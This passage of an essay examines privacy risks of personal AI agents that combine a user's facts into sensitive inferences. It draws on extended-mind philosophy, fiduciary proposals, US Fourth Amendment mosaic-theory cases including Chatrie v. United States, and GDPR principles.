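In most of the philosophers' examples, an outsider puts the facts together, such as the researcher who studies Annabel's DNA or the neighbour who guesses Jones's politics. But Ana's agent works for her. She chose it, asked it about the bus and the wine because she wanted help, and would be annoyed if it had forgotten her by the next morning.

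The user's choice weakens some complaints more than others. She can hardly object that the agent knows her, since she wanted it to. But thieves or opposing lawyers could still use what it knows against her, and it may also hold information about her sister, who never chose to share it.

### Wanting to be known

Some people want their assistants to know them. *Beyond the Hype* (2025), a study of how people use AI assistants, describes users whose main frustration was that the assistant didn't remember their preferences or carry a conversation from one session to the next. Register and colleagues think that even willing disclosure can reduce a person's privacy, but that a reduction isn't always bad. People give up privacy to doctors and spouses, and most would be worse off if they didn't.

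A more ambitious argument is that the agent's memory is part of the user's own mind. It builds on a thought experiment by the philosophers Clark and Chalmers in *The Extended Mind* (1998). Inga hears about an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he needs to remember in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address in it and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. They conclude that part of his mind is outside his head.

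If Ana's agent is like Otto's notebook, its records are part of her own memory, and nobody else has collected anything about her. On this view, when the agent combines two of her facts, she is thinking. *The Memory Wars* (2025) applies the idea to assistants with memory and predicts that changing assistants could feel like losing part of oneself. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a system for building personal agents, treats the agent's store as more plausibly the user's intellectual property than a by-product of the model, because the user directs the research, judges the answers and corrects the mistakes.

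Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's case. He consults the notebook constantly, he can access it easily, he believes what it says without question, and the information is there because he consciously accepted it at some point. They aren't sure the last feature is essential. A note that Ana prefers aisle seats could have all four, but the conclusion that she is in treatment for alcohol dependence has almost none of them. She didn't write it, she may not know it exists, and she has no reason to look it up, because she already knows whether she is in treatment.

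Feng and Liu (2025), in *Redefining External Memory in the AI Era*, propose that as AI becomes more personalised, the test for external memory should shift from what people deliberately record to what the system constructs about their beliefs and desires. By that test, the agent's conclusions could count as Ana's memory. But Otto's case is persuasive because he uses the notebook to decide what to do, whereas a conclusion Ana never sees affects only what the agent does.

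Even where the comparison fits, it doesn't justify the provider looking at what the user told the agent. Clowes, Smart and Heersmink, in *The Ethics of the Extended Mind* (2024), imagine that Otto moves his notebook to an online server, where anyone with access can follow his thoughts. Palermos, in *Mind my extended mind*, argues that if minds extend into devices, damaging such a device could count as assault. He has also proposed that only the person whose mind it is should have access to what is stored there.

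Clowes and colleagues point out that, to obey this proposal, a company would have to watch how a user uses her files to learn which ones are part of her mind. The company could avoid this by locking itself out of all its users' files. So the extended-mind argument, taken seriously, gives Ana a stronger claim against her provider.

### What did Ana agree to?

Ana chose to send each message. But when she asked about the bus, she could not have agreed to let the agent conclude that she was in treatment, because that conclusion also depended on a letter she hadn't yet thought of writing.

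She may still have consented, because people can consent to things that nobody has described in detail. A patient who agrees to a blood test doesn't know what the doctor will find, but she knows roughly what doctors look for and what they do with the results. Users of AI assistants often don't know even that much. Zaman and Hoque point out that companies often present memories as stored at the user's direction, although ChatGPT saves nearly all of its memories without being asked. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) argues that people can lose their sense of control when they can't tell how an assistant remembers and analyses what they say.

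In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), participants cared most about being asked in advance and having personal information removed, but the researchers doubt that people can easily give meaningful consent to systems this complicated. Better explanations might not help much. In *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who turn to chatbots for emotional support, those who knew more about how companies handle data weren't reliably more worried or more careful. How they could protect themselves depended on the options the company gave them.

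An agent could ask permission before saving each fact, but Frazier and Joseph think users would soon tire of this and agree to everything, as many do with website cookies. Ana would also have had little reason to refuse, since each fact looked harmless at the time.

It makes more sense for the agent to ask later, when it is about to use a conclusion it has drawn. Before it mentions treatment in a letter to an employer, it can ask Ana whether she wants that, and she can see what the letter would say and who would read it. However, she can't refuse a use she doesn't notice, such as when the agent uses a conclusion to change which job adverts it shows her.

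### Friendly machines

People may also tell an agent more than they meant to. Calo (2010) argued in *People Can Be So Fake* that machines designed to imitate people raise a privacy problem apart from what anyone does with the data, because humans seem hardwired to react to them as if a person were present.

Participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* told chatbots things they wouldn't tell another person, because the conversation felt private and free of judgment. But the confidentiality rules that bind licensed clinicians don't apply to chatbots. *Beyond the Hype* cites research in which older people gave medical and financial details to voice assistants they regarded as friends.

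Register and colleagues, however, cite studies in which human-like machines made people uncomfortable and sometimes less forthcoming, though the discomfort may fade with familiarity. A user may also benefit from saying more than she planned, for example if she finally describes her depression to a chatbot. Her consent is most doubtful if the company made the chatbot friendly in order to extract information, or let her believe the conversation was confidential when it wasn't.

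The agent's friendliness has little to do with Ana's case, though. She asked about a bus because she needed to catch one, and a curt agent would have collected the same four facts.

### Does it count if only a machine knows?

In 2005 the American judge Richard Posner defended a government programme that searched people's communications by computer. Crooked Timber's *Posner forgets himself* (2005) quotes his claim that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy". He argued that a computer isn't sentient, and that its initial sifting keeps most of the data from reaching an intelligence officer. By the same reasoning, Ana's privacy is intact as long as no employee of the company reads her notes.

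Posner has a point, since Ana might well prefer asking software about alcohol-free wine to asking a shop assistant who lives on her street. Register and colleagues similarly observe that if an AI therapist can't understand its patients in the relevant sense, and the provider keeps its records secure, a patient could get advice without anyone learning her secrets.

Müller (2009), in *Would You Mind Being Watched by Machines*, replies that either the machine understands the data and has breached privacy itself, or it doesn't and a person has to finish the analysis, which breaches privacy too. Müller thought that computers understood nothing. He cited searches for terrorists, which flagged so many innocent people that the results were useless until an investigator looked at them.

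Personal agents weaken that part of his argument, because an agent can finish the analysis and send the email without an employee's help. Register and colleagues describe two views of what it would take for an agent to understand what it is doing. On one, grasping the meaning of the information is enough, while the other also requires conscious experiences. They think AI agents could meet the first standard relatively soon and are less likely to meet the second.

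Ana's other complaints don't depend on the answer. A program can reject a mortgage application without understanding anything, and the applicant is no better off than if a person had read her file and rejected it. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, also says that an observer's intelligence doesn't determine whether it invades privacy. It accepts that a more intelligent observer picks out more useful information, which makes a more capable agent a greater worry.

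Other critics think the loss occurs when someone else gains the ability to look. *Surveillance by Algorithm*, a post on the blog Schneier on Security, cites James Clapper, then the US Director of National Intelligence, comparing the National Security Agency's stored data to a library in which very few books are ever read. Officially, the agency had "collected" only the books it opened. The post objects that, by this definition, a friend with thousands of books in his house has collected only the ones he has read.

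Automated processing also makes it easier for a person to understand the records later. In 2005 an investigator might have needed days to make sense of somebody's phone records. If an agent has written "in treatment for alcohol dependence", an employee can read that in a second, and so can someone who joins the company five years later. Posner is right that processing a record is different from reading it, but Ana loses some control over who learns the agent's conclusion once the agent writes it down.

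### Can the law make an agent loyal?

In *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations* (2026), users of AI companions managed their privacy both with the AI, which felt like a partner, and with the platform that held their data. One user said, "That is my information, and I have every right to it." Users may trust the companion but not the company, yet they usually can't confide in the companion without also giving the company the information.

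In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed as a remedy that online companies that invite people's trust and collect their data should owe them duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty similar to a fiduciary's. A fiduciary is someone whom the law requires to act in another person's interests, usually because that person depends on her and can't easily check her work. Doctors and lawyers, for example, learn sensitive things about their clients and may not use them against those clients. Balkin would make online companies' duties narrower than a doctor's, because people expect these companies to make money from data.

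The idea arguably suits personal agents better than the social networks and search engines Balkin was writing about. A human agent who buys and sells for someone else already owes that person a legal duty of loyalty. Software can't owe legal duties, so the company behind Ana's agent would have to owe this one.

A duty of loyalty would allow the company to combine facts about Ana, just as it allows her doctor to combine her symptoms, but it would restrict what the company did with the result. The company could use what it knew about her income and worries to find her a cheaper loan, but not to steer her towards an expensive one because the lender pays commission.

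In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen object that the directors of most large American technology companies already owe a duty to their shareholders. If a company makes its money from advertising, its shareholders' interests will often conflict with its users'. Balkin answers that a duty to shareholders has never required a company to break the law, so directors would have to comply with a statute that required loyalty to users.

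Balkin seems to be right about the law, but the company would still have a reason to interpret its duty as narrowly as possible, and Ana would struggle to notice a recommendation that was slightly worse than it should have been. The conflict is less serious if the company earns its money from subscriptions rather than advertising, because it has less to gain from disloyalty, although it would still want to make leaving difficult.

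Some AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh other interests alongside shareholders' profits. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty.

### People who never chose the agent

An agent that is perfectly loyal to Ana could still harm her sister. In a family quarrel over money, it might use what it knows about the sister's divorce to help Ana.

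Researchers have rarely studied people in the sister's position. In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants that end up involving people other than their main user. They counted 123 instances of involvement, only 8 of which arose simply because the user's data described the other person. Yet they note that an agent with access to messages, calendars and documents can bring together scattered information about people the user knows, including people who have never used the agent.

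Agents may also fail to identify these people. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 97 invented situations in which sharing one person's information would also expose someone else's, such as sharing a group photo or a joint calendar. Six of the models correctly classified the information as belonging to several people more than 90% of the time, but seven of the eight scored below 74% when asked to identify the other people affected.

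Five models also scored below 77% at judging whether sharing the information was appropriate. That score is hard to interpret because the right answer was always no, so a model that objected to everything would have scored 100%. The models came from the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, and newer ones would probably do better, but an agent still has to notice people before it can protect them.

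The sister may have no grounds for complaint. People remember what their relatives tell them and ask friends for advice about it, and we don't generally think they need permission. The divorce is part of Ana's life too. If she could never mention it to her agent, she couldn't ask the agent how to support her sister.

On the other hand, the sister was confiding in Ana, not in a technology company. The agent has only Ana's side of any quarrel. The company may also know more than Ana does. If their mother and the sister's manager use the same agent, the company holds three accounts of the same divorce, even if it never combines them.

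The sister's complaint against Ana is therefore weak. She has a stronger one against a company that uses her email to build a lasting profile of her, as Muse's pages on contacts could do. Ana doesn't need such a profile to be kind to her sister, whereas an agent that reads the email to answer Ana's question is doing roughly what Ana would do herself.

Frazier and Joseph ask whether a colleague or spouse could add an entry to a user's memory store without the user's knowledge, such as "Jonathan prefers short replies to emails". If so, Jonathan could choose his agent carefully and still end up with a user model that other people partly wrote.

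### Diaries and human assistants

People have long kept records of themselves and others. A diarist may write about her own drinking and her sister's divorce on the same page, and a good secretary may know more about her employer than his wife does. Clark and Chalmers suggest that a secretary could hold some of her employer's beliefs, as Otto's notebook holds his.

| | Diary | Human assistant | Personal agent |
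|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | What the owner bothers to write down | What one person notices and remembers | Potentially every message, purchase and appointment |
| Search | Somebody has to read it | Somebody has to ask, and the assistant may refuse | A question takes seconds |
| Copying | Page by page | She can repeat what she knows, but nobody can copy her memory | Anyone with full access can copy the whole store at once |
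| Compelled access | A court can demand the book | A court can question her about what she remembers | A court can demand the records from the provider |

Ana would at least know what was in a diary, because she would have written it herself. A long diary also gives its owner a little protection. Twenty handwritten volumes might contain everything someone needs to work out a secret, but few people would have the patience to find it.

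The human assistant is a closer comparison, because she also draws conclusions. Frazier and Joseph imagine an executive assistant who knows her employer's Social Security number, his last three addresses and when he needs a coffee, though he never asked her to remember any of it. If a human assistant had arranged Ana's bus, wine and letter, she might well have guessed about the treatment. A tactful one would have kept it to herself, and Ana might have been grateful. This suggests that we care more about an assistant being discreet than about how little she knows.

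But a human assistant's memory fades, and she can't work for millions of people at once. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, says that friends forget, misremember and check in, whereas a log does none of these things and stores the system's interpretation of what the user meant. This contrast is slightly overstated, since a company can design an agent to ask questions and delete old entries. Human assistants also have faults that software lacks, such as gossiping and sometimes holding a grudge after they leave.

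The comparisons are weakest for compelled access. A court that wants Ana's diary will usually have to ask Ana, who can hire a lawyer and object, but it can go to the provider for her agent's records, and the company may then be the one that decides whether to object.

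## What have American courts said about aggregated data?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, so the police usually need a warrant from a judge to search someone's home or belongings. But this applies only to searches, and courts long held that watching a person in public or getting her records from a company didn't count as one. Under those rules, officers could have gathered details of every bus journey and purchase Ana made in a year without asking a judge, because they didn't need permission for any one of them.

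The mosaic theory is the idea that courts should judge many small acts of information gathering together. If it is right, collecting records of a year's purchases can be a search even though looking at one receipt is not. American judges have used the idea since the 1970s, but the Supreme Court may have made it unnecessary in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the most important ruling for personal agents.

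### State secrets and criminal records

The mosaic theory began as an argument for government secrecy. In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), opponents of the Vietnam War sued over the interception of their messages, and the government refused to say whether it had intercepted any. A federal appeals court accepted the refusal. It compared intelligence work to building a mosaic, in which a trivial fact may complete the picture for a foreign analyst. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). It let the CIA withhold the names of institutions that had worked on its MKULTRA mind-control research, because someone who learned an institution's name might be able to work out which scientists had taken part.

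This argument is too hard to refute. Almost any fact could be the missing piece of somebody's mosaic, so an agency could use the argument to withhold nearly everything.

In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), the Court used similar reasoning to protect a private person. A CBS journalist and a press group had asked for the FBI's criminal record on Charles Medico, whose family's company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. Any arrests or convictions would already have been on public record somewhere. The justices still agreed that the FBI could refuse, because a computerised summary in one place is very different from records scattered across the country's courthouses and police stations.

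Reiman later made much the same point about drivers. But the case concerned a freedom of information law, so the ruling limited what the FBI had to give journalists, not what it could compile, and the bureau kept its files on more than 24 million people.

### Four weeks in a Jeep

In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the police used a radio beeper to help follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Supreme Court held that this wasn't a search, since anyone could have seen the car on the road. It added that different principles might apply if technology ever allowed much broader surveillance.

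In *United States v. Maynard* (2010), a federal appeals court held that police conducted a search when they tracked Antoine Jones's movements by GPS for 28 days. The police suspected Jones, who ran a nightclub in Washington, of dealing cocaine, and had attached the device to his wife's Jeep without a valid warrant. Judge Douglas Ginsburg reasoned that a stranger might see any one of Jones's trips, but nobody would see all of them. He wrote that a month of trips reveals far more than each trip does, and can show that a driver drinks heavily or is receiving outpatient treatment. In another of his examples, a woman's visit to a gynaecologist reveals little by itself, but a visit to a baby shop a few weeks later would suggest that she is pregnant.

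That is almost exactly Ana's situation. Ginsburg also pointed out that the government itself often relied on the mosaic theory in national security cases.

The Supreme Court heard the same case as *United States v. Jones* (2012), and all nine justices agreed that the police had conducted a search. Five of them relied on the officers' physical interference with the Jeep. An overlapping group of five thought that long-term tracking invaded Jones's privacy, but they disagreed about why.

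Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four justices, emphasised duration. Before GPS, the police rarely had the resources to follow anyone for weeks, so people reasonably assumed that they wouldn't. He didn't say exactly when tracking became a search, but he thought four weeks was clearly too long. Justice Sonia Sotomayor was more concerned with what the trips revealed, since even brief tracking could expose a visit to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic.

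The Supreme Court explained aggregation most clearly in *Riley v. California* (2014), which requires a warrant to search an arrested person's phone. *When Can the Government Get Your Data?* (Solove, 2026) quotes the Court's explanation that a phone holds notes, prescriptions, bank statements and videos that "reveal much more in combination than any isolated record". But that phone was in the suspect's possession, whereas most of an agent's memory is on a company's servers, where a different rule applied.

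### Records held by companies

Under the third-party doctrine, people lose constitutional protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. The Supreme Court established this doctrine in two cases. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), it held that a bank customer had no protected interest in his cheques and deposit slips, because by giving them to the bank he had taken the risk that the bank would pass them on. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), it ruled the same way on the phone numbers a person dials.

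Applied strictly, this doctrine would leave Ana with no constitutional protection for anything in her agent's memory. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made the first large exception. The government had obtained a robbery suspect's phone records from his wireless carriers without a warrant, and the records listed the cell towers his phone had connected to. The Court held, by five votes to four, that getting seven days of these records was a search.

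Chief Justice John Roberts declined to apply the third-party doctrine because the location records were far more revealing than a list of dialled numbers. He also reasoned that people didn't really share the records, since nobody can live normally without a phone and every phone creates them. The Court described its decision as narrow. It left bank records unprotected and declined to say whether the police could get less than seven days of location data without a warrant.

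### Kerr's objections

The law professor Orin Kerr has argued since 2012 that no court could apply the mosaic theory consistently. One problem he raises is which surveillance to count together. If officers follow a suspect for two days, track his phone for three and check street cameras for another two, it isn't clear whether a court should count seven days of surveillance or three shorter periods.

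Choosing a time limit causes further trouble. *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (Kerr, 2026), filed in *Chatrie*, describes a hypothetical rule under which obtaining one week of records is a search. The police could obtain records covering six days and 23 hours, then do the same again. A court would need another rule to prevent this, and probably a third to prevent officers from evading the second.

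His most important objection is that the police often couldn't know whether they were about to conduct a search. "The invasiveness of new facts always depends on what else we know," he writes. In the earlier calculation for Ana, her letter raises the probability that she is in treatment to 71% if somebody already has her bus and wine requests, but only to about 11% if nobody does. So a detective who asks for the letter would need to know what his colleagues have already collected to tell whether he is conducting a search.

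Alito's practical answer in *Jones* was that officers who aren't sure whether their surveillance counts as a search can get a warrant. This works when they have enough evidence to get one, but early in an investigation they often don't. People also exploit most numerical limits, yet lawmakers still find them useful. Kerr's best evidence comes from the lower courts, where he says that after fifteen years, judges who accept the theory still mostly look back at what the police did and decide whether it felt like a search.

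### What the Court decided in *Chatrie*

In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Security cameras recorded him apparently talking on a phone, but the police couldn't identify him. They obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to say which phones were near a crime scene around the time of the crime.

Google could answer because more than 500 million people had switched on Location History, a feature that recorded where their phones were. It first gave the police anonymous data on 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union during a one-hour period. The officers chose nine of them, and Google gave them the movements of those nine, inside and outside the circle, over two hours. The officers then asked for the names of three users, one of whom was Okello Chatrie.

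On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that getting this data was a search. Justice Elena Kagan, who had joined Alito's opinion in *Jones*, wrote for the majority. She treated the case as easier than *Carpenter* in every respect except the length of time.

| | *Carpenter* | *Chatrie* |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the records | Wireless carriers | Google |
| Period the Court ruled on | Seven days | Two hours |
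| Typical number of locations logged per day | 101 | About 720 |
| Precision | An area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles | About 20 metres, sometimes with the floor of a building |
| Did the user switch the recording on? | No | Yes |

The government argued that two hours were too short to reveal much. It pointed out that a single stop at a doctor's office doesn't show why someone went. This argument used the mosaic theory against the people it was supposed to protect, because if only the whole picture is private, the police can take small pieces freely.

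Kagan replied that a single trip can be private enough to protect, and repeated Sotomayor's examples of the psychiatrist and the abortion clinic. The police could also choose which two hours to look at, such as the hours of a political rally. More fundamentally, she wrote, quoting an earlier case about thermal imaging, protection doesn't depend on "the quality or quantity of information" officers obtain. An officer who opens a front door slightly and sees only a rug has still searched the house. In the Court's leading case on wiretaps, the police had recorded only 18 minutes of conversation.

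The government also relied on the third-party doctrine, arguing that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Location History. Kagan doubted that this was much of a choice. Google prompted people repeatedly and warned Android users that their devices wouldn't "work correctly" without it. The prompt didn't say how often Google would record their location or that the police might get the data. Almost everything people do on a phone, including sending an email or adding a calendar entry, also requires them to agree to something. She concluded that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

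She also compared Location History to a personal journal. Users consulted it to remember a restaurant or a holiday, and could edit it. A user would reasonably see it as his own, like his emails, documents, photographs and calendars, even though Google stored it.

The Court sent the question of whether the warrant was valid back to a lower court. Chatrie's victory may not help him, because courts can admit evidence from an invalid warrant if the officers relied on it in good faith. According to Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment*, that is how Carpenter eventually lost.

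### Did the Court abandon the mosaic theory?

On one reading, it did, because the theory was a way to explain how surveillance that starts out as no search can become one, and Kagan's opinion removes the need for that explanation, at least for phone location data. Collecting two minutes of the data would presumably be a search, just as collecting two months of it would be. In a footnote she asks the kind of questions Kerr asks, such as whether an officer with a six-hour allowance could collect data from 6 a.m. to noon and then start again at 12:30. Kerr had supported the government, which lost the case, but his view on this point largely prevailed.

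On another reading, the Court moved its concern from what the police take to the database they take it from. Kagan wrote that a time limit does little to reassure people when officials can pick the hours they want from "an all-encompassing database". The danger is that they can reach all of a person's movements, which she called a "virtual panopticon". (Just Security thinks this is the first time a majority opinion has used the word.)

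Solove supports a version of this view. He finds three grounds for protection in the opinion: the type of data, the method of surveillance and the amount of data. He thinks any one of them is enough, so an "exhaustive chronicle" of someone's life would be protected even if each item in it were dull.

The focus on the database explains the decision better. If amounts never mattered, it would be hard to say why the police need a warrant for two hours of phone location data but not for someone's bank statements. The Court distinguished them because location records as a whole are much more revealing. So aggregation still helps decide which kinds of records are protected, but once a kind is protected, the police can't avoid the warrant requirement by taking only a little.

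This arrangement deals with many of Kerr's practical objections, because a court can decide once for each kind of record and the police can look up the answer. But he would dislike the reason for it. In defending geofence warrants, he argued that judges shouldn't be "dazzled by the size of databases" when a computer scans millions of accounts and people see only the matches. He thinks the size of a database reflects how a company designed its network, not how badly anyone has invaded a user's privacy.

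A case would be harder if the police collected several kinds of unprotected records from different companies and combined them. The original mosaic theory might treat this as a search, and so might Solove's account if the result were detailed enough. But if only the database matters, there may be no single database to worry about. *Chatrie* doesn't settle the question.

One later ruling fits the concern with databases. Reason's *Judge says warrantless Flock search violated driver's Fourth Amendment rights* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal judge held that a warrantless search of a licence-plate database had violated a driver's rights. Anyone on the street could have read the plate, but the judge called the camera system "a type of indiscriminate mass surveillance". In what seems to be the same case, Police1's *Judge rules Okla. deputy's warrantless ALPR search violated Fourth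 Amendment* (2026) reports that a deputy had started following a rental car only because it had California plates, and that the judge excluded the evidence. This is one trial judge's decision, and other courts may disagree.

### Gorsuch's property argument

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that the police had searched Chatrie's data, but he would ask whether the government had searched something that belonged to Chatrie, rather than what people reasonably expect to be private. He thinks judges can't measure those expectations and shouldn't invent them.

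He thought it had. Google's terms called the data "your" information, and Chatrie could review, edit, export and delete it. More than half of American states treat digital records as property in some way. Google could use the data too, but, as with a driver who hands his car keys to a valet, letting someone else use property doesn't mean giving up ownership of it.

This approach doesn't need a mosaic theory, because one page of a diary belongs to its author as much as the whole diary does. For the same reason, it ignores what is special about aggregation. It would also leave people unprotected wherever they have no property right. Dorf on Law's *Chatrie and the Supreme Court's Embrace of Privacy Doctrine* (2026) finds little in existing law to suggest that internet users own this kind of data. No other justice joined Gorsuch, but Law & Liberty's *Chatrie and the Long and Winding Road to Privacy*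 predicts that his opinion may matter more than the majority's in the long run.

### The dissents

In his dissent, Alito relied on the duration of the tracking, as he had in *Jones*. He thought two hours was clearly too short to raise the concern he had about four weeks of tracking in that case. Chatrie had also chosen to turn on a feature that most Google users did without, and Google was free to use the data for advertising. Alito thought this resembled *Miller*, with Google in place of the bank. He compared Chatrie to a traveller who lets a travel agency keep a record of his trips in return for advice, and who couldn't have objected if a nineteenth-century grand jury had demanded the record.

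He also rejected the property argument, reasoning that the police received only a spreadsheet Google had made from Chatrie's files, not the files themselves, and that nobody owns the fact that Chatrie was near a credit union at a certain time.

Alito's most persuasive argument concerns the limits of the majority's rule. Bank and card records can show which doctors people visit and which causes they support, yet under *Miller* the police still don't need a warrant for them. He asks how the rule applies to Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments, and Kagan has no clear answer. He adds in a footnote that companies like Google run many of these services at once and have reasons to combine the data, which will make it harder to treat each type of record differently.

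Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately to say that she accepts *Carpenter*. She dissented because Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed data about his movements in public.

### How this might apply to Ana's agent

Alito's footnote could describe a personal agent. One paragraph of Ana's memory store may contain a location, a purchase and a private letter, and each might have a different level of protection under the old categories.

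The majority's reasoning suggests that the police would need a warrant for nearly all of it. Kagan named emails, documents, photographs and calendars as things users see as their own, and an agent works with all of these. Its memory is at least as revealing as a list of locations. Most assistants have memory on by default, so Ana has done less to create the record than Chatrie did. If the agent is part of how she uses her phone, asking it for a bus is also one of the "ordinary things" people do with phones.

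The government would have some good replies. The Court framed its holding in terms of location data, and Just Security calls the decision "narrow and incremental", though Solove calls it the most important Fourth Amendment case of the century. A prosecutor could also argue that Ana really did share her facts, because she wanted the agent to use them. The Court has long held that people who confide in someone take the risk that he will tell the police. Whether this applies to Ana depends on whether her agent is more like a confidant or a calendar. Posner's claim that a machine can't invade privacy would actually help her here, because it implies that sharing facts with the agent isn't sharing them with a person.

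Protection is less certain for the agent's own conclusions. Kerr thinks that files people store online have the same protection as belongings in a rented locker, as long as they control what goes in. He doubted that Location History qualified, because Google generated the records and users apparently could only delete them. Ana's uploaded letter would be protected under that test, but a note that she is "in treatment for alcohol dependence", which the agent wrote and she has never seen, might not be. Gorsuch's argument might not cover the note either, since she can't edit or export a note that the company doesn't show her. *Carpenter* helps her more, because the Court protected cell-tower records even though most people had never heard of them and didn't control them.

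Instead of requesting the notes, the police could order the company to ask the agent a question, such as whether Ana has a drinking problem, and receive a one-sentence answer. Under Kagan's reasoning, it would not matter that the answer is short. Alito might say that the answer, like Google's spreadsheet, is a fact about Ana and not one of her papers.

Police could also ask which users had looked for a bus to a particular clinic. The legal scholar Paul Ohm warns that such "reverse searches" will spread from location data and search terms to chatbots (Stanford CIS, 2026). He thinks they probably violate the Fourth Amendment. The Court did not settle this in *Chatrie*, leaving open whether even a warrant can authorise a search that begins with a place and looks for a suspect.

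Ana's sister would probably have no protection if the police found her email about the divorce in Ana's account. Under a rule that Alito cites, defendants can't rely on a violation of someone else's Fourth Amendment rights.

### Rulings on chatbot logs

By early December 2026, no American court appears to have applied *Chatrie* to chatbot logs, though investigators have sought or used them. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* lists arson, child exploitation, fraud and vandalism among the offences involved. If investigators get a warrant first, as they did in a federal case in Maine that Best Lawyers describes, a court may never have to decide whether they needed one.

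The two closest rulings came before *Chatrie* and address a different question, whether chats have the special protection that the law gives to preparations for a court case. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could use material a defendant had created with an AI system. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, one of his reasons was that the defendant had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his prompts or the answers. Courts use the same phrase to decide what counts as a search, so prosecutors may well quote him. But Rakoff wasn't deciding whether the police needed a warrant, and his reasoning is hard to reconcile with what Kagan later wrote about emails and documents on a company's servers.

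A New York state judge gave a user more protection in a private lawsuit. The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026) reports that Justice Rhonda Fischer blocked a demand for the user's ChatGPT records because they were legal research and preparation for the case. That argument wouldn't protect records of everyday questions, such as ones about buses and wine.

The December order to release the Tumbler Ridge attacker's conversations concerned whether records in a civil case should stay sealed, so it doesn't address aggregated data either.

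### A limit on the state

The Fourth Amendment cases are all about what the government may do. Even if courts give an agent's memory the strongest protection available, the government will still be able to search it with a warrant, and the rule won't stop a thief, an employer or a lawyer in a civil case. It also may not stop the police from buying similar information. According to Just Security, *Chatrie* "tells us nothing" about purchases from data brokers, and Solove's answer to whether the government can still buy such data is "maybe".

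These cases also don't directly address what a company may collect, keep or infer. The Court treated Google's database as dangerous in the hands of the police, but it didn't suggest that Google had done anything wrong by building it. No court had ordered Google to move Location History onto users' own devices, but it did so in July 2025, almost a year before the ruling, and says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data.

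## What does data protection law require of an agent's memory?

The Fourth Amendment limits what the police can take from a company. European data protection law also limits the company itself, which needs a legal justification for collecting personal data, keeping it and drawing conclusions from it. German judges recognised the problem of aggregation 27 years before Judge Ginsburg wrote about Antoine Jones's trips in the Jeep.

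### The German census case

In 1983 West Germany planned a compulsory census that included questions about people's religion, jobs and commutes, and several groups of citizens challenged it. In its *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983*, the Federal Constitutional Court explained why the answers to such ordinary questions could be dangerous. A computer could store them indefinitely, retrieve them within seconds and combine them with other records into a nearly complete profile of someone's personality, and that person would have little control over the profile's accuracy or use. With automatic processing, the court wrote, "it can therefore no longer be assumed that any data is insignificant".

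This meant that nobody could judge how sensitive a fact was without also knowing what the authorities wanted it for and what they could link it to.

The court recognised a right to "informational self-determination", which lets people decide, in principle, who may have their data and for what purpose. But it added that people can't have complete control over information about themselves, because that information also reflects their dealings with others.

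The court let most of the census go ahead, provided the legislature added safeguards. It struck down provisions that allowed officials to check the answers against local population registers and pass individual records to other authorities. It held that when the state makes people hand over data, the law must normally specify what the authorities will use it for. It also held that the authorities can't keep identifiable data for purposes they haven't yet decided on.

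The judges made an exception for statistics, because nobody can list in advance everything a census will be useful for. In return, the authorities had to keep the answers confidential and remove identifying details as soon as possible. A personal agent's memory also has uses that nobody can list in advance, but its provider can't remove the identifying details, because the agent has to know whose calendar it is managing.

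The judgment restrained the state, and no law forces Ana to tell her agent anything. But the GDPR applies similar principles to companies.

### Necessary for what?

Suppose Ana lives in Madrid. The GDPR then covers the company that runs her agent. The table applies three GDPR principles to her bus request, first with a broad purpose and then with a narrow one.

| Principle | What the company must do | If the purpose is "to be a helpful assistant" | If the purpose is to find this bus |
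|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose limitation | Collect data for a specific, stated purpose and not reuse it for an incompatible one | The agent can use the request in almost any later task | Using it in a letter to an employer needs a separate justification |
| Data minimisation | Process only the data necessary for the purpose | Nearly any fact about Ana might help | The agent needs a destination and a time |
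| Storage limitation | Keep identifiable data no longer than the purpose requires | The company can keep it for as long as Ana uses the agent | The company can keep it until she has caught the bus |

With the broad purpose, the word "necessary" restrains the company very little, because almost any fact could turn out to be helpful one day.

The GDPR requires purposes to be specific, and in 2013 EU regulators advised that a phrase such as "improving users' experience" is usually too vague. Regulators have since applied the same idea to agents. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a report on agents in January 2026. Its chapter *Data protection and privacy risks* warns that organisations may define purposes broadly enough to cover anything an agent might do, and tells them not to give an agent access to information just because it might be useful later. Spain's data protection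 agency, the AEPD, says in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) that using an AI agent "is not a purpose in itself".

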